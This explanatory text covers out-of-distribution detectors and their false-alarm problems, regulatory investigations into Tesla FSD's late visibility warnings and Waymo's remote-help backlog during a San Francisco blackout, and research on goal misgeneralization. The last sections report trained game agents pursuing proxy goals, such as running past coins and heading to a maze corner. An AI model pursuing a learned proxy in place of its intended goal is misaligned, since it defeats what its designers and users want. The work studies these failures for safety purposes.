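**Distance from a centre.** Deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD) trains a network φ to map familiar inputs close to a point c. Training minimises the average squared distance, usually with a penalty on large weights, and the same distance is the score for a new input:

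s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

In the standard version, engineers set the centre c to the average output of the untrained network and keep it fixed, so training changes only the mapping. A network that mapped every input to c would have a perfect training score but could not tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. To make this less likely, engineers leave out the constant terms that would let the network ignore its input.

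A related score, the Mahalanobis distance, uses a classifier's internal features e(x) and a separate centre μ_k for each class:

s(x) = min_k (e(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_k)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features normally vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 3 adds 9 to the score when the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 1 when its standard deviation is 3.

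### Filters and wrappers

Hodge and colleagues divide detectors into filters and wrappers. A filter (M_OOD ⊂ M) is part of the model it monitors. One example is the highest class probability, which the classifier already calculates. Filters are efficient because they need only one algorithm, but their performance depends closely on the model's. A wrapper, M_OOD(M), is a second algorithm around the model. Engineers can tailor its separate assessment to the task, but a wrapper often works with only one model and involves trade-offs with that model's performance.

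The York review lists SMIRK's autoencoder as a filter, but by the review's definition it looks more like a wrapper, because it is a separate network that examines YOLOv5's output. Its independence from YOLOv5 is limited because it was trained on the same development data and receives only the image regions that YOLOv5 has put in a box. For a safety argument, these dependencies probably matter more than whether the autoencoder is called a filter or a wrapper.

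### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with good error rates can still produce mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a camera records 100,000 frames, of which 0.1 percent, or 100, are unfamiliar. A detector catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It raises 95 true alarms and 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995 false ones. The proportion of alarms that are real is

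95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9 percent.

SMIRK's video runs at ten frames per second, so 100,000 frames last less than three hours, and there would be an alarm about every two seconds on average. For half of the alarms to be real, the engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to just under 0.1 percent. In practice, false alarms come in clusters because one odd shadow can affect many frames in a row, so a driver might notice fewer but longer interruptions.

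SMIRK's results show a similar problem, even though unfamiliar objects were much more common in its data. In the verification, the check removed 3,069 detections within 80 metres. Only 307 (10 percent) counted as false positives, and the rest were correctly located pedestrians. In the developers' tests, 431 of 451 removed detections (96 percent) were false positives. Both used the same autoencoder and threshold, but the people and shapes in the pictures were different.

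Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make its operators distrust it. But they consider a low rate of missed unfamiliar inputs more important for safety than a good overall score. That is reasonable if the fallback is harmless, such as a delivery robot stopping in a corridor. It is less convincing for SMIRK, where a false alarm can stop the car from braking for a person.

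### The 2025 critique

The alarm calculation assumes that a detector can catch 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many popular methods have no sound basis for detecting such inputs. These methods use the features or the uncertainty of a classifier trained only on familiar classes. Such a classifier learns features that distinguish those classes from each other, but those features may not distinguish them from anything else. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs can confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs.

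To show this for features, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector using the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

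Better distance measures could help only if the features contain the information needed to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both kinds of images, although an ordinary detector can't train on the unfamiliar ones. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's error (1 minus AUROC) was over 5 percent on a difficult set. They call this error irreducible, which is a little strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one can't.

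They also found that keeping only the most useful feature directions improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. Engineers would therefore have to know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

A classifier's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar, because the classifier can be uncertain about a familiar image that contains two objects and confident about an unfamiliar one. Across 14 image classifiers, methods based on the classifier's output accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images on average when thresholds were set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, more than 90 percent of examples from two other data sets passed as familiar.

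A safety engineer could reply that the origin of an input matters less than whether the output is wrong. If a picture contains two objects, the classifier may well choose the wrong label, so an alarm is useful even though the picture is familiar. This is a good reason to use uncertainty estimation to predict errors. But uncertainty estimation doesn't help with inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, and engineers most want a separate detector for those.

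### Ensembles, outliers and autoencoders

Ensembles are a popular remedy because networks that agree on familiar inputs may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues object that disagreement shows uncertainty about which model is right, and that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulates. They argue that it would vanish with unlimited data, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Their experiment used a network with a fixed set of features and a probability distribution over the weights of its last layer. As they added training data, the distribution narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network.

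That experiment did not use an ensemble, so the extension to ensembles rests on the argument alone. The argument is convincing for a small last layer, because plenty of data can determine its weights. Large networks can agree on every familiar input and still differ on unfamiliar ones, because familiar data does not determine how they behave on the rest. Their disagreement may therefore shrink as data is added without disappearing. The critique still gives engineers a good reason to retest an ensemble after adding data, instead of assuming that its detection has improved.

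Another remedy is to train with examples of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then correctly rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. SMIRK used cylinders in a similar way and was tested on other simple shapes. Those tests provide little evidence of how the system would treat a scarecrow.

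Training a classifier to be unsure about outliers can also do harm. In another experiment, this improved detection on most of the sets with new classes but reduced accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift by more than 10 percent. A detector that flags the construction worker's unfamiliar clothes works against the purpose of the system, because the car should still recognise him as a pedestrian.

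The main argument concerns classifiers, so it does not apply directly to SMIRK's autoencoder. But the critique also covers models that learn what familiar data looks like and score how probable each input is. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same probability density. However, under the unfamiliar curve, 2 is about seven times as likely as it is under the familiar one, and −2 is about 400 times less likely. A detector needs this comparison, which a model of familiar data alone can't provide. An autoencoder has a similar limitation, because its error measures how hard a picture is to rebuild, not where the picture came from.

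### Measurable requirements and independent monitors

Hodge and colleagues are more optimistic about detection, but they want developers to specify a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, rather than just "a robust OOD detector". SMIRK did this only indirectly, with a numerical limit on false positives but none on how many correctly recognised pedestrians the OOD check could reject. Misses within 50 metres rose nearly eighteenfold but stayed below the general limit of 7 percent. A separate limit for the check, applied to each type of pedestrian, would have drawn attention to the construction worker.

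The critique shows that such a requirement must also specify which unfamiliar inputs engineers use to measure the detection rate, because a detector that finds pyramids may not find animals. The York review also reports that measured performance depends heavily on this choice, and that standard test sets are lacking outside image analysis.

The review also recommends redundant monitors that cover different things, including the sensors, the context, the model's response time and its outputs. Suppose engineers add a second detector with the same error rates to the earlier calculation, and raise an alarm only when both flag a frame. If the detectors' errors are independent, they catch about 90 of the 100 unfamiliar frames and produce about 250 false alarms instead of 4,995, so roughly a quarter of the alarms are real. Raising an alarm when either detector flags a frame would catch more than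 99 of the 100 but nearly double the false alarms.

Two scores from the same network are hard to make independent. When Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis distance to the highest class probability, the combination helped in some cases but did not consistently beat either score alone. If the network's features are the same for a dog and a cat, both scores will miss the dog. Monitors that use different information are more likely to fail independently. A light sensor can detect nightfall without a learned model, and a radar can measure the distance to a pedestrian regardless of clothing.

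## Two failures on public roads: Tesla's visibility warning and Waymo's requests for help

In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone for its driver-assistance software. The software, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, steers, brakes and follows a route, but a person must watch the road and take over when necessary. Because glare, fog or dust can blind a camera, Tesla also added a degradation detection system, which should warn the driver when the cameras' view becomes too poor. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has nobody at the wheel, so its cars send questions to remote staff when a situation is unclear. Both companies use a person as the fallback, and both have had problems with this on public roads.

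### Tesla's late warnings

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD in an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, it closed that evaluation and opened an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It recorded these actions in two separate documents, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency needs an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

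The investigation covers nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where the system again did not detect the conditions or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

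A hypothetical example shows how early a warning has to come. A car is travelling through fog at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. The driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, and hard braking then slows the car by 7 metres per second every second. The car covers 45 metres before the brakes act and another 30²/(2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres before it stops, 109 metres in total. The driver therefore needs the warning at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the lorry. If the warning comes only one second before, the car still hits the lorry, but an engineer who counted only detections and misses would record a success because the detector correctly recognised the fog.

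Glare and fog cause covariate shift because they change what the camera records but not whether there is a vehicle ahead. But NHTSA calls such conditions "relatively common during vehicle operation" in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 numbered questions for Tesla. Tesla may have trained the detector on plenty of foggy pictures and still have set its threshold too high. For two versions of the detector, NHTSA asks for the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training data, the thresholds, and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first appears, and how long the driver then waits for an alert.

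### The update and the missing chime

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, and affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it. NHTSA is concerned about the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated", although in March 2026 it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

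The nine crashes are probably not all of them. Tesla said limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents. To calculate the detector's failure rate, engineers would need both a complete list of crashes and a count of how often FSD encountered fog or glare and the driver got a warning in time.

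NHTSA also asks which changes since April 2023 were meant to reduce unnecessary braking and slowing in poor visibility, and whether they made the system miss more real hazards. It asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Frequent false alarms give a company a motive to make each alarm less intrusive, but it is not known whether this was Tesla's reason.

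The detector has a harder job because it relies on the same cameras as the driving software. It may still recognize strong glare, because the picture looks washed out. Thin fog seems harder to detect, because the picture may look normal even though a car 150 metres ahead doesn't show up in it. A radar echo from that car would reveal that the cameras had missed something. NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The title is suggestive, but it isn't evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

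A driver can also notice fog without help, but can't tell from the fog alone that FSD has stopped coping with it, particularly if FSD has managed well in bad weather before. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and in another, chief executive Elon Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Anyone who took these statements to describe the operational design domain would conclude that it includes fog and glare. Tesla's website does state, in smaller print, that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

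### Tesla's position and the state of the investigation

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the letter. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including those about the individual crashes, the changes to the system and the radar document. The August deadline still applied to the questions about the chime and the detector's error counts. *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, a Digital Trends article about a crash on 13 October, describes the investigation as still under way. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a defect finding or a recall over visibility.

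In that crash, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and struck a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part. If his account is right, a yellow message without a chime would not have woken him.

Tesla says its technology has largely overcome the problem. On an earnings call in April 2025, it claimed that a breakthrough, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation from glare. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that have it. In November 2026 Tesla began to release version 15 of FSD, which it says offers "25x better handling of safety critical cases". According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), Tesla has not explained how it defines a critical intervention or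 what it measured the improvement against.

Tesla's best argument is the overall record. Its own report for North America gives 6,006,200 miles per major collision with FSD engaged, against 660,164 for the average US driver and 2,031,221 for manually driven Teslas with the active safety features on. No independent body has audited these figures, and they measure FSD together with a supervising driver. They also average over all conditions, so FSD could have an excellent average and still be dangerous in fog or glare. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 0.1 percent of FSD miles passed through dense fog or blinding glare, and FSD had a major collision every 100,000 miles there, 60 times its average rate, only 6 percent of its major collisions would happen in those conditions.

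### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the electricity company PG&E cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights failed across the city. Jacobs reported in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that the outage affected over 130,000 customers and that Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Occasionally it first asks remote staff to confirm its choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that these requests arrived in a "concentrated spike". The resulting backlog delayed replies, which added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

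At 4 p.m. Waymo was still telling journalists that its service was running. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a Waymo car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire, and he reported other blocked locations over the next hours. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana replied that all the locations were clear, though her teams were still finding new ones, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to the depots in waves. The service resumed the next day.

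Waymo gave more detail at a City Hall hearing, covered by CBS News in *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. About 70 people are on duty at any time to help the company's whole fleet, and that night the requests overwhelmed them. Most of the cars pulled over and parked, but 63 were reported stopped in intersections, less than 1 percent of the number of successful crossings (7,000). This percentage can understate the disruption, because it includes only reported stops and one stopped car can hold up a whole street.

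A detector of unfamiliar inputs in each car would not have helped much, because dark traffic lights were familiar and the cars already had a rule for them. The number of cars that met one at the same time was unusual, but no single car's camera could show that. The cases were not independent, and the arrangement for requesting help failed even though most of the individual decisions were sound.

### How the queue grows

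Suppose that staff can clear 120 requests a minute and that, after the lights fail, 200 arrive every minute. These numbers are invented, as are all the others in this calculation. With λ for arrivals per minute and μ for the number that staff can clear, the queue after t minutes is

Q(t) = (λ − μ)t

and a new request then has to wait

W(t) = Q(t)/μ

minutes. The queue grows by 80 a minute, so after 15 minutes 1,200 requests are waiting and a new one takes 1,200/120 = 10 minutes. After half an hour it takes 20. Each reply may still take a member of staff only a few seconds, but the car has been standing at the junction for most of that time.

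The queue also outlasts the spike that caused it. If new requests fall to 100 a minute after 15 minutes, staff reduce the backlog by only 20 a minute and need another hour to clear it.

A waiting car probably won't send new requests, so arrivals would slow as the queue grows. Suppose a fleet has 4,000 cars, and each moving car has a 5 percent chance of sending a request in any minute. At first the fleet sends 200 requests a minute. The queue stops growing when 1,600 cars are waiting, because the other 2,400 send 120 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can handle. By then 40 percent of the fleet is stopped, and each car waits more than 13 minutes. These figures could be too low, because stopped cars also get in the way of moving ones, which may then need help themselves.

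On a normal day, the same staff would be more than sufficient. Let each of the 4,000 cars have a 2 percent chance of sending a request in any minute, independently of the others. The average is 80 a minute, with a standard deviation of

√(4,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 9.

A capacity of 120 is about 4.5 standard deviations above the average. Requests would exceed it about once in 100,000 minutes, or once in ten weeks, and staff would catch up a minute later. A manager who saw months of such data could reasonably conclude that the company had enough staff. A blackout raises every car's chance of requesting help from 2 to 5 percent, and demand then exceeds capacity every minute until the lights come back or cars stop moving.

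Growth makes this worse if the company plans as if cars request help independently, because random fluctuations shrink relative to the average as the fleet grows. With 40,000 cars, the average would be 800 requests a minute and the standard deviation about 28, so the same 4.5 standard deviations would require spare capacity for only 126 more requests a minute. That is a margin of 16 percent, compared with 50 percent for the smaller fleet. If a blackout raised each car's chance of requesting help in a given minute to 5 percent, the company would receive 2,000 requests a minute with capacity for 926. It would fall behind faster than the smaller company, though both were equally well staffed for ordinary days.

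### Waymo's change and its critics

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early on, "out of an abundance of caution", and writes that they worked during smaller power cuts. After the December failure, it began sending its cars information about regional outages so they would cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews.

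This is a sensible repair because it gives each car information it lacked. A car that can tell half the city has lost power needn't treat each dark signal as a separate problem. But the requests were meant to catch mistakes. If staff would have corrected one crossing in 1,000, again an invented figure, then 7,000 crossings without requests would include seven uncorrected mistakes. Waymo's post gives no figure for how often a confirmation changed what a car did, so it is hard to judge how much safety the company gave up.

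Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, is more concerned with what a car does while it waits than with the length of the queue. An automated car that can't continue should bring itself to what engineers call a minimal risk condition, such as being parked at the kerb. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the term needs a minimum standard, because a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, has not reached safety. He would arguably put such a car at level 3 of the usual automation scale, where the system still depends on a person to take over, rather than level 4, where it doesn't.

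Smith also suspects that companies manage such queues badly. He says this is speculation, but photographs of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis make it plausible. If one car blocks five others and staff answer the five first, none of them can move. Staff would have to find and free the front car first, which is difficult if the company treats every car as a separate case.

Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, while Waymo, in its post, blamed the backlog and did not mention lost connections. Both explanations could be true in different parts of the city. The cause matters for the remedy, because adding staff would not help a car that has no connection.

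The proposed remedies differ too. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over on their own, and he blames the requirement for a mobile connection. Riggs's proposal deals better with a network failure. Backup staff would help in situations that a car can't handle alone, provided that they can reach the car and that there are enough of them when every car needs help at once.

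Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks regulators should now demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake. Waymo's repair gives its cars information about outages, which helps them with dark traffic lights but wouldn't get them past the rubble, closed bridges and people in the road that they would also meet after an earthquake.

### What regulators have done since

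California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and its Public Utilities Commission, which license robotaxis, said after the power cut that they were looking into what happened. Neither appears to have published a finding. Officials have since taken steps on similar problems, but not specifically on the events of that evening.

Waymo cars were part of another gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and Lurie then asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). It is not clear whether a backlog of requests was to blame again. The same month, the US transport department urged developers to stop driverless cars from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances, as Law360 reported in *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Pho (2026) described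 proposed federal standards with the same aim in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*.

In November the DMV ordered Waymo to stop driving on California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) connects the order with recent encounters in construction zones on Highway 101. Construction zones are a different kind of unfamiliar situation from the blackout, and the order was not a ruling on how the cars behaved in the blackout.

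### When fallbacks fail together

Engineers often justify a fallback by multiplying probabilities. Suppose a car needs help on one trip in 1,000, and help is unavailable on one trip in 1,000. If the two are independent, a car is stranded on one trip in a million. Now suppose a blackout affects one trip in 10,000 and causes both problems at once. Blackouts alone then strand a car on one trip in 10,000, 100 times the calculated rate.

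The power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights and led Waymo's cars to send more requests for help than the staff could answer. If CBS News is right, it also cut connections to the cars. The power cut also congested the streets, making it harder for the cars to pull over, and kept the police busy at junctions. Something similar can happen within a single Tesla. Fog can hide the vehicle ahead from the driving software and also leave the detector without a clear sign that anything is missing. A driver who hears no alarm then assumes that all is well.

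### Harm without a wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues contrasted goal misgeneralization with failures of capability, which they said risk only accidents due to incompetence. In Tesla's crashes, FSD lost track of vehicles or never detected them, which can be explained without supposing that it pursued an unintended goal. One person died. NHTSA has not established that a defect caused the fatal crash, and the driver was responsible for watching the road. But if the agency's concern proves right, incompetence and a late warning were enough to cause a death, and "only" understates the risk from failures of capability.

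The harm is limited to what one car can do at motorway speed, which is presumably the sort of limit Langosco and colleagues had in mind. But the investigation covers more than three million vehicles, and if their detector has a weakness, many of them will share it. A bad threshold in the detector can therefore endanger traffic in fog across the country, while a human driver who can't see endangers only the traffic nearby.

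Waymo's case is harder to classify. The cars had crossed 7,000 dark signals, so they had not lost the ability to do so, and capability misgeneralization is at best a loose description. Goal misgeneralization fits no better, since the company had programmed the cars to ask for confirmation and they did. The policy worked roughly as intended, and the trouble came from the system around it. A stopped car does little damage by itself, but one of these blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire.

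One part of the contrast is correct: greater competence reduces the harm when the goal is right. Better vision in fog would make FSD safer, and faster replies to the Waymo cars would have cleared the junctions. The Waymo cars also did not resist correction. When the company finally told them to pull over, they did so or returned to base.

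## The CoinRun and maze agents that kept their skills and missed the goal

In 2021, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play simple video games and then tested them with the rewarded object in a new place. The agents still jumped over obstacles and found their way through mazes, but they often headed for the wrong spot. In 2022, the team presented these results as the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The cause of a failure can be easier to find in a game than in a car on a public road, because researchers can move a single object, repeat the test hundreds of times and look inside the network.

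### How the agents learned to play

Langosco and colleagues adapted the games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels. Each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with only the screen's pixels as input. Layouts and obstacles differed from level to level, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a few routes.

The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an actor and a critic together. The actor is the policy, which gives each possible action a probability. The critic estimates the value V(s) of a state s, which is the reward the agent can expect from there, with later rewards counting slightly less. In these experiments each step of delay reduced a reward by 0.1 percent, so a reward of 10 for a coin 100 steps away counted as 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.05.

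After a batch of play, the algorithm estimates each action's advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the reward to expect after taking action a in state s. An action with a positive advantage did better than the critic predicted, and the algorithm makes it more likely. To keep each change small, PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

Here ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and ε was 0.2. If a jump had a probability of 0.5 and turned out well, raising that probability above 0.6 in that round doesn't increase the objective any further. The algorithm strengthens whatever the agent did before an unexpectedly good result, and nobody tells the agent what the goal is.

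### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for taking the coin, which ends the level, and no reward for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test, Langosco and colleagues put it at a random place that the agent could reach. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

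An agent that ignores the coin will still collect it quite often, because many coins lie on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. That was only slightly more than the 55.50 percent for a crude policy that chose at random among three rightward moves. They think the trained agent's small lead plausibly came from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall without turning back for the coin behind it.

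For a fairer comparison, Langosco and colleagues used how often a skilled agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed visible coins less often than that, so the coin may have attracted it slightly.

The researchers then trained more agents with randomly placed coins in some of the levels. Randomising 2 percent of the levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin in the test, and randomising more helped further. The incentive to pursue the coin was tiny. If an agent always runs right and picks up half of the randomly placed coins by accident, it misses the coin in 1 percent of its training levels and loses an average of 0.1 points per level out of 10. The improvement did not require weighting the training data to match the test, which would have meant counting each randomised level fifty times.

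Moving the coin is an easy fix, but someone has to think of it, just as someone would have to think of repainting the delivery robot's blue doors. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explores training based on regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward, as a way to avoid relying on that foresight.

Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom work for the company Aligned AI, report a different fix. Their algorithm takes the start of 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and produces two candidates for what earned the reward in training. A person compares a picture for each candidate and picks one. The agent then trains on the new levels with that candidate as its reward. After this training, it collected the coin in 71.70 percent of test levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for outsiders to check.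 It also needs examples of the new situation before the agent can handle it.

### What the actor and the critic learned

In training, both the coin and the wall next to it signaled that a reward was close. To find out which the critic relied on, Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. In maps of the pixels that most influenced the critic, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

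The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The actor passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, though it would have stopped there or returned if it had followed the critic's estimates. The critic had learned something like "reach the wall" and the actor had learned "move right", although both used the same layers to process the picture.

The actor's rule determines what the agent does after training, because the critic is used only during training. A better critic might therefore not be enough to correct the agent's behavior. Even if the critic had valued the coin correctly, it would have rated "move right" as highly as "get the coin" as long as the coin stayed at the right. The critic's estimate would also be a poor measure of progress, since it rises near the end wall whether or not there is a coin.

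### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in three other games. In one, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in the top right corner, and when the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse went to the corner anyway.

They also trained mice with the cheese at random places within a region around that corner. Mice trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large. This result is less encouraging than the one for CoinRun, probably because the randomised coins could be anywhere in a level, whereas heading for the corner of the maze still took the mouse most of the way to the cheese.

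In a second maze game, the reward was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not rely on location. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). The training did not establish whether colour or shape mattered, so they call this goal misgeneralization only on the assumption that the designers wanted lines.

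In the last game, the agent collects keys and earns a reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

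### Agents and devices

An agent that runs past a coin and an agent that falls into a pit both score 0. To distinguish these failures, Langosco and colleagues borrowed an idea from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). *Agents and Devices* describes a system either as a device, meaning a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by the function it optimises. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone.

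Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what the system did. For a candidate reward function R, p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ, and η_agt(R) is the probability assigned to R beforehand. Adding up all the candidates gives

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

The corresponding sum over devices d is

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average for the trajectories it produces there. The condition on reward rules out agents that still reach the intended goal. The inequality rules out those that wander about or get stuck. The same quantities also show which goal fits best, because

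η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

Each step the mouse takes towards the corner and away from the cheese makes "reach the corner" more probable as its goal. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind define goal misgeneralization without comparing how probable different goals are.

Langosco and colleagues tried out their definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The possible goals were the squares that a walker could reach. A device was a table that gave one move for each kind of square it might be facing (empty, wall, start or goal). Smaller numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation:

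| Behaviour on the grid | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the walker that goes to the old place, the gap is 15.9. With natural logarithms, this makes the agent description about 8 million times as likely as the device description.

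The table shows that the definition can work, but it isn't strong evidence about trained networks. The researchers wrote the rules for all four behaviours themselves to imitate what they had seen in the games. They did not run the calculation on the CoinRun agent. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that sensible prior probabilities for goals are hard to choose.

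The result also depends on which devices one allows. A device that sees only the square in front of it can't follow the rule "go to row 3, column 18". If it could also read its coordinates, a long enough table would send it there from anywhere, and only a low prior probability would count against that device. The CoinRun agent seems closer to the borderline than the mouse, since "go right, and jump if something is in the way" is a short rule. Finding the corner takes different turns in each new maze, which is harder to put in a short table.

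Armstrong and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without devices. Let π be the agent's policy, and let π^R and π^R′ be the best policies for the intended reward R and some other reward R′. In the training environments, all three behave about the same. In the new environments, π still behaves like π^R′ but no longer like π^R. This definition is simpler than the earlier one, but taken literally it covers too much, because for any policy one can invent a reward function that gives 1 for whatever that policy does and 0 for everything else. A delivery robot that freezes in the dark would then count as competently pursuing the goal of freezing in the dark. The prior probabilities in the earlier definition make it more complicated, but they can penalise such contrived goals.

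### Which proxy an agent learns

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills; otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves and fails as soon as anything changes. Some proxy must also correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it in the new environment.

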